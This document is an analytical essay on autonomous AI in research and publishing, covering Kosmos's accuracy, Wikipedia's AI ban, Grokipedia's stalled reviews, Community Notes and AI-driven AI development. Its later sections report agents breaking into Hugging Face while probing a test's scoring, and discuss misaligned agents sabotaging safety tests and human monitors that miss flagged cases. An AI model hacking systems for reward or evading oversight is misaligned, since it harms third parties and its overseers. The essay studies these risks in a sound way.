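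A proper comparison would randomly assign the same questions to guided and unguided versions of a system, give both the same budget, and not tell the judges which version produced each answer. If the true success rates were 60% and 33%, researchers would need to test about 50 drugs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Gottweis and colleagues say that large-scale laboratory validation isn't feasible, so we may have to wait for an answer in medicine.

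Such a comparison is easier to run on papers. In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall et al., 2025), researchers could give feedback to a group of AI agents after each stage of a machine-learning project. Reviewers gave the resulting papers an average of about 4.4 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for papers the agents wrote alone. The gain was modest, came from older models, and still left the papers well short of the usual standard for acceptance. I expect the value of guidance to depend heavily on when it comes, since a comment on a finished draft cannot fix a badly chosen experiment.

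### Which of a machine's statements are right

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, can work for up to 12 hours without anyone intervening. People give it a dataset and a goal. It then runs analyses and literature searches in parallel, uses the results to choose what to run next, and writes three or four reports. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) measured the accuracy of Kosmos by asking scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts below are the only ones that fit the published percentages.

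| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

That row covers only 19 interpretations, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. It is the weakest row but also the most important, because a biologist usually reads a report for its interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

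In one of its successes, Kosmos received unpublished data on the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. Like the researchers, it found that the main change was in how cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates for the most affected molecules were almost identical to theirs. But it also ruled out that the cells were making these building blocks from scratch. The data could not support this conclusion, because they recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how quickly cells were making it. More computing could not have settled the question without another experiment.

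Mitchener and colleagues also asked the research groups they worked with how long they would have taken to reach the findings of a full run, and the average answer was about six months. A separate estimate comes to about four months' work, based on reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each (375 hours) and doing 166 analyses at two hours each (332 hours). This second estimate measures effort rather than knowledge, since a good scientist might have reached the same finding after reading 50 papers.

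Neither estimate subtracts the time people spend checking the results. Each of the three or four discoveries in a run rests on about 25 claims, so a run produces roughly 90 claims. At the measured accuracy, about 18 would be wrong, and nothing in the report would show which. At two hours per claim, a scientist would need about a month to check them all. Kosmos might still save several months, but only if its main finding were correct and worth having. Mitchener and colleagues themselves say that finding the valuable discoveries takes a lot of expert time and that no automated method can do it reliably.

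### More papers on fewer topics

Even if systems like these make each scientist more productive, scientific knowledge as a whole could grow more slowly than the number of papers. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI, and checked its labels against experts' labels. They then represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and compared how widely the papers that used AI and those that didn't were spread.

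Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards areas that already have plenty of data.

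Suppose ten biologists each study a different protein and publish one paper a year. With AI they publish three each, but all 30 papers are about the two proteins with the best datasets. Each biologist has done well, but nobody is studying the other eight proteins.

Productive scientists in well-funded groups may be more likely to take up AI, so the threefold difference doesn't mean that AI tripled anyone's output. The study also covers decades of AI tools, most of which people operated themselves, so it provides little direct evidence about autonomous systems. The 4.63% contraction is also fairly small, and some concentration is useful because teams working on the same topic can check each other's results.

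Still, it is evidence against assuming that machines will broaden research by themselves. Kitano hopes that they will test the hypotheses that people find unpromising. They could, but someone has to reward them for it, and so far there are signs that they narrow research instead. One of the original authors in the Kirgis study said that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded them. An agent that learned from peer-review scores or citation counts would have another reason to choose topics where data already exist.

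### Learning from machine-written results

Narrowing can get worse if machines learn from each other's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. The text gradually deteriorated, which they called model collapse. By the ninth version, a passage that should have been about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

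Rare facts are especially vulnerable. Suppose 1% of patients react badly to compound X, and a model learns this from real patients. It writes 100 imaginary patient reports, a second model learns only from those and writes 100 more for a third, and so on. The first 100 reports have a 37% chance of never mentioning the reaction, in which case no later model can learn about it. If the process continues long enough, random variation alone gives the reaction a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of ending up in every report.

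The result depends on throwing the original data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out how the error grows. If the first generation has an error of 1 and each generation produces the same amount of data, the error after n generations is:

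- n, if each generation replaces the data;
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulate.

After 100 generations, the first gives an error of 100 and the second gives about 1.6. The second never rises above 1.65. Shumailov and colleagues also found much less deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

This is reassuring for science, because scientists don't usually delete old measurements. But the calculation assumes the errors are random. If every machine repeats the same mistake, keeping the old data reduces the mistake's effect but doesn't remove it. A machine that cannot distinguish measurements from another machine's conclusions may also give both the same weight.

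Even without any training, errors can compound when one result is used as a premise for the next. Suppose 20% of the claims in a database are false, which is close to the rate for Kosmos, and a new conclusion depends on three of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three is false. If a check first removes 80% of the false claims and none of the true ones, the share of false claims falls to about 5%, and the chance of a false premise to about 14%. Machines can therefore safely reuse machine-written results if the original data remain available, the entries show which claims are measurements, and an independent check removes most of the errors first.

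### Where the machine has to wait

Autonomy has helped most with reading, programming and routine data analysis. Agents can do these for days without supervision, and when they fail, it is usually not because they cannot operate the tools. They can also propose sensible hypotheses. In the Kirgis study, the authors thought the agents' early ideas resembled their own first approaches, and three of Kosmos's findings matched work people had already done. There is much less evidence that agents can decide when they have tested an idea properly or what a result means.

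In machine learning, that judgment limits progress even though experiments are quick. In biology, progress also depends on slower laboratory work. Co-Scientist took two days to propose that certain pieces of DNA carrying antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. Its proposal matched what another team had found but not yet published. That is impressive, although people had told it what to explain, and biologists could be confident in the answer only because the other team had done the experiments.

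As with replications, a laboratory that can test only 20 drugs a year gains nothing from a longer list of equally good candidates, but it does gain if a machine chooses better ones. If the share of tested drugs that work rises from 5% to 20%, the laboratory finds about four working drugs a year instead of one.

There can be far more possible treatments than any laboratory could test. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for single treatments, and that many drugs can form 2.6 million pairs and about two billion combinations of three. Co-Scientist proposed combinations for leukaemia, and researchers tested seven of them on two cell lines. The drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects in one line, while in the other some strengthened each other and some interfered.

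Robots can run more tests on cells, as Adam did with yeast, but they can't make a disease develop faster in patients. Macular degeneration usually worsens over years, so a trial of whether ripasudil preserves people's sight will take far longer than Robin took to suggest the drug.

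## Encyclopedias and fact-checks written by machines

Most people learn about a drug or a politician from encyclopedias, search results or social media rather than research papers. An AI system can write this material without laboratory work, so its autonomy depends mainly on the publisher's rules. English Wikipedia bans most text from language models. Grokipedia has a model write and revise its articles. The social network X lets AI systems draft fact-checking notes, but people decide which notes readers see.

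### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers accepted the current ban on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous rule had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the change.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bars editors from using a model to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. They may use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, or to improve their own writing if they review its suggestions and it adds no content. Editors soon narrowed the second exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes. Correcting punctuation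 or splitting a long sentence is allowed, but rephrasing a paragraph is not. Editors can also ask a model to look for problems, such as a summary box that contradicts the article.

The ban follows from an older rule that articles may contain only what reliable published sources support. Wikipedia's information page on large language models warns that models sometimes draw conclusions that appear in no source. Such a conclusion would break the rule even if it were correct. If a machine discovered that compound X slows disease Y, editors could not add this to an article until a reliable publisher had checked and reported it.

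Enforcing the ban is difficult because nobody can be sure whether a language model wrote a paragraph. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. Some people naturally write like a language model, so editors need more than stylistic evidence before they punish anyone.

Once editors are reasonably certain that a model wrote something, they don't have to find a specific mistake before removing it. Anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it follows the rules. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content extends this to a user's whole series of edits. Other editors can undo the series without reviewing it if the edits fit a pattern of very likely AI use and the user:

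- is blocked for using AI;
- is inactive;
- has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up; or
- is the subject of an agreement among editors that removal is appropriate.

If the user was the only significant contributor to an article, an editor can propose deleting it, and an administrator may delete it after five days if nobody objects. Anyone can restore the material, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

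Suppose a blocked user leaves behind 1,000 statements written by a model, 900 of them accurate. At ten minutes each, volunteers would need about 167 hours to check them. Removing them all takes a few minutes and eliminates the 100 errors, but readers also lose the 900 accurate statements until someone vouches for them. Removal seems reasonable for an encyclopedia that depends on unpaid labour, but it would be a poor rule for a publisher that could pay for the checking.

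The ban may also exclude some good work. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, found more and more signs of AI text in its participants' articles in early 2025, but its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* says that using AI wasn't necessarily a problem.

Wikipedia has long let programs do some of its editing. In 2002 a program called rambot turned census data into short articles about American towns, and it started the vast majority of Wikipedia's articles on them. Another program, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to find vandalism and undo it. People approve and supervise such programs. In practice, how much autonomy a program gets depends on the task. It may not write a paragraph about vaccines, but it may remove an obscenity by itself, because anyone can easily see and reverse a mistake.

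### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it now has more than six million. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles and decides which changes to accept. At first readers could not edit anything. Since version 0.2, they can suggest a change by highlighting a passage and filling in a form, as *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* describes. By early 2026, Grok itself was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

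In the first months, half of all suggestions received a decision within about three minutes, but a quick decision isn't necessarily correct. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The latest batch of files, released the day before, mentioned him several times.

Then the decisions stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision in the three months before August. Archived copies of about 480 other pages showed no change to the text after 24 April either. When SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, sold shares to the public in June, several readers suggested adding this to its article. Nobody could reasonably dispute the fact, but the suggestions were still waiting in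 August, along with about 13,000 others. (Later accounts disagree about whether reviewing has resumed.)

The record of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. Someone or something rewrote much of the encyclopedia in March, and the software could no longer find the passages that many suggestions referred to. It relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the article still seemed to include them. For example, nine of the ten approved edits from one week to the actress Prunella Scales's entry now appear as rejected. Readers can't tell from this log what Grok changed or why.

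Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes, and they have no other editor to turn to when Grok doesn't respond. Thirteen users had submitted more than 40% of all human suggestions, but they could do nothing about the freeze except complain on social media.

### Comparing the two encyclopedias

Any comparison has to account for how much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia. The European Digital Media Observatory reports that Musk said he had asked Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, correct them and add context. Some entries are almost identical to Wikipedia's. If Grokipedia gets a king's birthday right because a Wikipedia volunteer did, that is little evidence that a model can write an encyclopedia alone, and mistakes that appear in both can't be attributed entirely to Grok.

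The fact-checking website PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia entries and found that the new material in them lacked references, had citations that didn't support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Grokipedia had labelled many of its entries "Fact-checked by Grok".

A larger comparison, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had many more citations, but that Grokipedia had largely dropped Wikipedia's restrictions on sources. Some citations linked to conversations with Grok. According to figures from Mantzarlis quoted in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on blacklisted sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

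Ratings of sources can also be unfair to Grokipedia. Wikipedia's editors enforce their own list of unacceptable sources, so Wikipedia will do well when researchers use that list to rate sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis describe such lists as incomplete and treat them as a rough guide. But a conversation with Grok is a bad source for an article by Grok by any reasonable standard, because it adds no independent evidence.

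Political slant is harder to measure. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians on both sites. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February, Grokipedia's version was further right for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats.

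They then compared the lean with how 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress. Votes give each politician a score s, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The average difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly:

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227s

Grokipedia's biography is about 0.18 further right for a conservative with a score of 0.5, and about 0.05 further left for a liberal with a score of −0.5. The difference is zero at a score of about −0.3, so biographies of many Democrats hardly differ.

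Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideological differences and does not favour a party. The exaggeration is well supported, since the lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The claim that it does not favour a party is less certain, because in the example the conservative moves almost four times as far as the equally extreme liberal. That could mean that Grokipedia favours conservatives, that Wikipedia favours liberals, or both. In a test for one kind of favouritism, they found no clear sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent money.

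The program also can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. Grokipedia calls Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, "a longstanding pro-life advocate" when it reports that he signed an abortion law, while Wikipedia reports only that he signed it. The program rated Grokipedia's sentence as almost certainly written by a supporter of conservatives, but a neutral author might have included the phrase because it is true and relevant.

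*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, summarises two earlier studies, which found that both encyclopedias mostly frame issues in a left-leaning way and that Grokipedia is modestly to the right of Wikipedia. So a shift to the right could sometimes be a correction. To find out, researchers would have to check the disputed sentences against good sources, because a score for tone doesn't measure accuracy.

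### Community Notes

Musk also owns X, where the arrangement is very different. Members of its Community Notes programme can propose notes under misleading posts and rate whether other members' notes are helpful. In July 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI systems that draft notes. These systems can't rate notes, and their drafts go to the same human raters as everyone else's.

A simple majority could let the larger political side decide everything. X therefore requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 raters tend to agree with each other, another ten usually take the opposite view, and two notes receive these ratings:

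| | Larger group: "helpful" | Smaller group: "helpful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Note B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The notes are equally popular, but only note B has support from both groups, so only note B appears.

The real program doesn't ask anyone about their politics. It works out each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and fits a formula to all the ratings at once:

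predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support that comes from shared opinions. What remains is the note's quality score, which in the published version of the rule has to reach about 0.40. In the example, let "helpful" count as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, give the two groups viewpoints of +1 and −1, set the average at 0.4 and ignore differences in generosity. Note A's ratings then fit a quality of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Note B's fit a quality of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, because each group gives it an average of 0.9. (The real calculation also includes corrections for small numbers of ratings.)

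Notes that pass this test seem mostly accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues checked 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They found that about 97% were entirely accurate and about half cited highly credible sources.

But many accurate notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), it reported that 209 of the posts, or 74%, showed no note to ordinary users. This is a predictable result of the rule, because the program can't distinguish a true statement that one side refuses to accept from a partisan one.

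Notes can also arrive late. Chuai and colleagues, in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024), found no clear reduction in engagement with misleading posts and suggested that notes appear too slowly to affect posts while they are spreading fastest. AI can make notes faster to write, but people still take as long to rate them.

All three studies cover notes written before X admitted AI writers, so the 97% may not apply to AI-written notes. An AI system that learns from ratings might become better at finding evidence that both sides accept, or only better at sounding fair. Raters would have to open the sources to tell the difference. Raters also have no special expertise in technical subjects, where people of every political view may share the same mistake.

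### When machines rely on each other

These publishers affect each other, and AI systems increasingly use them as sources. By March 2026, AI systems such as ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times and Wikipedia about 25 million times. Grokipedia's share is small, but a mistake in it can reach people who have never visited the site.

Marchal and colleagues worry about "epistemic drift", a danger that arises when the systems they call epistemic agents learn from one another. In one of their examples, an agent writing about the stock market finds a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other agents repeat the report, and soon it appears to have many sources. Agents might even trade on the story and help make it true.

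Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose three encyclopedias each have a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. If they research it separately, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If two copy the third, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, but a reader who compares them will still feel much more confident. An agent that treats Wikipedia and Grokipedia as independent sources makes this mistake whenever Grok has copied the passage from Wikipedia.

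Marchal and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Demonstrated competence.** Agents should pass tests in a field before people rely on them there. The tests should cover whether they can distinguish fact from opinion and keep up with new information. An agent that learns of a new pope, for example, should also update what it says about the Church's current views.
- **Falsifiability.** An agent should show its evidence and reasoning, and state what would prove it wrong. (Certificates for individual claims are a stricter version of this.)
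- **Honest conduct.** It should admit uncertainty, look for evidence against its own view and change its mind when it finds some.
- **Records of origin.** Signed records should show which agent produced a claim, from what material and on whose authority.
- **Knowledge sanctuaries.** Libraries, universities and similar institutions should maintain protected collections of knowledge that people have vetted, so that both people and machines have something to check against.

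They also want people to keep up the habit of inquiry, through education and by supporting librarians, journalists and academics. The sanctuaries need this because a protected collection will go out of date unless some people can still judge what belongs in it.

Records of origin would help most with copying. If Grokipedia marked each passage taken from Wikipedia, another agent could count the two as one source. Wikipedia's page histories already show which account made each edit, but not whether a model wrote the text, so its editors have to guess. Signed records would make their job easier, although people hiding their use of AI could still retype the text. Marchal and colleagues warn that detailed records of authorship could help governments or companies spy on people.

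Competence tests would be useful for Grokipedia, where the same model proposes and approves changes, but they would not have prevented the freeze in April. A model could pass every test and still leave an article wrong for months because its owner had switched off the review system. Marchal and colleagues also call for public logs of important updates and a way to get errors corrected. For an encyclopedia, these seem at least as important as the model's ability. Someone outside the company would need the power to require a correction, or at least to attach one to the article.

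Community Notes meets part of the competence requirement, because raters judge each AI draft before the public sees it. But their ratings test whether people from different sides find the note helpful, not whether it is true. A developer could improve the test by also sending a random sample of notes to specialists who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Wikipedia is the closest of the three to a knowledge sanctuary. Its ban is a fairly crude way to protect it, but the effects of a more permissive rule could be hard to reverse. If models filled Wikipedia with plausible errors and later models learned from them, editors might struggle to find a source that the errors hadn't influenced. Wikipedia also needs volunteers, and it will probably gain fewer new editors because it has fewer visitors. The number of visitors fell 8% in 2025, partly because people were getting answers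 from AI instead.

### People are biased and slow too

A defender of Grokipedia can fairly object that Wikipedia's editors aren't a neutral standard. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four mistakes or omissions per article in Wikipedia and about three in Britannica. Britannica disputed the result. That same year, a false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for about four months, which makes Grok's three-minute decisions look attractive.

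Encyclopedias written by people can also be politically biased. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on US politics and found that Wikipedia's leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's. But the more often people had revised a Wikipedia article, the less biased it tended to be. This suggests that Wikipedia's strength is that biased editors with different views can correct each other.

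Grok does most of the editing on Grokipedia. If Grok has a bias, that bias may appear across six million articles, and a reader who notices has to get a correction approved by the same model that made the mistake. Several models from different companies might do better if they could challenge each other's edits and their disputes were recorded publicly. They would still need some independent evidence, since they may have learned the same errors from the same text.

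The objection is strongest for articles that hardly anyone edits. A crowd can't correct an article on a minor chemist if only one person has ever worked on it. A model could compare thousands of such articles with their sources and report contradictions, which Wikipedia's rules already allow if a person makes the changes. It would also be reasonable to let a model correct simple facts by itself, such as a town's population, when an official source gives the new number and anyone can undo the edit. Rambot did something similar more than twenty years ago.

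A direct test of speed and accuracy would be fairer than comparing Grokipedia's best months with Wikipedia's worst mistake. Researchers could collect several hundred real errors that appear in both encyclopedias, report them in the usual way, and record how many each corrects within a day, a week and a month. They would also need to measure how often each accepts a false correction, because an encyclopedia that approved everything in three minutes would fix real errors quickly but also accept every false correction. Preferably, they would run this second test on private copies to avoid misleading readers.

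## What can go wrong when research systems act without supervision

A research system that can run experiments or access other computers may do harm directly, even if everything it reports is true, whereas a false encyclopedia article does harm only if somebody believes it. The system might discover something that people could use as a weapon, or damage something while looking for information. A system that does AI research might also help build a successor that nobody can control.

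### Dangerous knowledge

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks of AI systems that do science according to the user's intent, the scientific field, and what the system affects. *Nature Communications* published a later version as *Risks of AI scientists* (2025). The last column of the table applies the classification to an invented accident with compound X.

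| | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User's intent | Direct harm; harm through a series of innocent-looking requests; no harm | None: a chemist wants to treat disease Y |
| Scientific domain | Chemical, biological, radiological, physical, informational, emerging technology | Chemical: the machine's recipe for compound X gives off a toxic gas |
| Effect on the environment | Nature, human health, society and the economy | Health: the gas injures people in the laboratory |

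The user's intent matters most when choosing a precaution. Tang and colleagues want formal training and licences for users, and regular audits of usage logs. These could stop some malicious users, but the chemist in the example would have a licence and no sign of misuse in the logs. To prevent accidents, Tang and colleagues would also train systems to recognise risks and would supervise how systems use their tools. A malicious user who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking requests might pass a check on each one, so someone has to review the requests together.

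Checking whether results are correct doesn't prevent the harm that dangerous knowledge can do. Graded autonomy gives a machine more freedom where people can easily check its results, but a correct recipe for a poison is more dangerous than an incorrect one. A laboratory therefore has to decide separately whether anyone should look for a result and who may see it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much AI helps people without training. It describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. The other had only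 the internet.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete all three tasks, but nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The team had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

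Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The real danger may be smaller than the trial suggests, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and some tasks were easier than the real work. It may also be larger, because the models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial provides little evidence about autonomous research, because people did all the physical work. A robotic laboratory that accepted orders from anyone might remove obstacles that a chatbot does not,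 which is a reason to control who can use such laboratories.

### Harm done while looking for information

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI at first reported that they were looking for the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. A later investigation by the research non-profit METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), suggests that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scoring worked. The attack became part of that effort, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

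When the agents cheated on the test, they proceeded as a research system does. They lacked a piece of information, worked out how they might get it, and acted. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. Similarly, a machine that studies compound X might make better predictions with medical records it has no permission to read. People already accept that a good question doesn't justify every way of answering it. For example, a doctor may not read strangers' records just because they would improve her study.

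The way people reward a system can make such breaches more likely. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that autonomous agents are especially good at earning a reward without achieving what the reward's designers wanted. According to Mother Jones, some of the problems in OpenAI's test were impossible. A system should be able to get credit for reporting that it can't complete a task or that it would need access it doesn't have, an option the agents in the Kirgis study lacked.

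People may also struggle to work out afterwards what an unsupervised system did. METR's three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because they did not have time to read all the records themselves. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and would prefer independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigations.

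### AI research that improves AI

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to develop the next ones. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) track this change at the leading companies by collecting figures that the companies have published about themselves. They consider doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it separately. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

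| Function | What companies report | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. | Direct the agents and combine their work |
| Reviewing it | People review less than 0.01% of agent activity. | Read a small selection of cases that AI monitors have flagged |
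| Making decisions | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. | Set the overall direction and approve major steps, such as releasing a model |

Each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it, and the figures mostly count activity, so an agent could spend 5.7 workdays on code that nobody needs. The 26% also means less than it might seem to, because Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. But in their more detailed account, they write that people still make those decisions and that this part of the handover is the least advanced.

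People could gradually lose control of the direction of research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except choose the direction. Companies have a strong incentive to reduce people's role further. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, so removing the wait would let each session finish in a fifth of the time if nothing else changed. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect AI to develop its successors without people by 2027 or 2028.

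One concern is that an AI agent used to develop new models could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It could influence how they train the next model, or sabotage the tests that should reveal the problem. The next model might then have similar aims and greater ability, and could do the same to its own successor. Errors can build up in a scientific database too, but a misaligned agent might also try to hide the problem.

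Most of an agent's work is probably routine, so it is not alarming in itself that people review only a small share of it, but the serious cases need to reach them. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. If 90 of those flags concerned serious sabotage and people chose 50 at random, they would come across a serious case about once every 22 weeks. Finding serious cases therefore depends on the AI systems that reduce 100,000 flags to 50, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

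Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security services already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how quickly people act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

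In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a firmer limit, under which no AI system could improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that it is unclear what meaningful approval would involve. After a workshop with 20 participants, they recommended four safeguards:

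- Developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they consider them safe, even if agents do most of the work.
- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
- They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
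- They should have enough security to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

The first two should be in place before agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where losing the agents would reduce productivity more than losing half the engineers and researchers. Anthropic may well have reached it, although its share of AI-written code isn't enough to tell. The other two should be in place before agents can quickly give themselves or other systems catastrophic abilities with fairly little computing power and hardly any human help, a point they may never reach.

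None of the four requires a person to approve each experiment, so a company could adopt them all and still let agents do most of the research. The first would be the hardest to meet. It would require developers to understand the evidence for safety themselves, and to rely on an AI system's assessment only if they had a compelling reason to trust that system.

### Should full autonomy be ruled out?

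Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, give 12 arguments for a ban on full autonomy. They use a scale on which a system at the first level pursues goals that people set, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. Their first argument is roughly:

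1. A system that can develop its own objectives may replace the ones people gave it.
2. Some of the possible replacements would be disastrous for humanity.
3. Without human oversight, nobody may be in a position to stop the system.
4. Therefore, people should not allow such systems.

They also argue that systems trained on human data pick up human faults such as prejudice and deception, which may become visible only after people start using the systems. They don't want the ban to expire, because some of their reasons for it will not go out of date.

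The first argument applies mainly to open-ended science, the top level of King's scale, so it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply to a closed-loop laboratory with a fixed goal, and it doesn't require a person to approve each step. Even for open-ended science, the third premise depends on what the system can do, so the argument is much weaker for a yeast robot than for a system that can use the internet, spend money or train other models.

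*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* also raises a concern about "transcendent knowledge", results so advanced that people can neither verify nor control them. People might use such results as they would an oracle's, without knowing whether they were safe. People can fail to understand a result without facing this danger, since physicists could still check the AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors by calculation. If people can't check a design even by calculation, they have good reason not to build it, though not necessarily to stop the AI from proposing designs.

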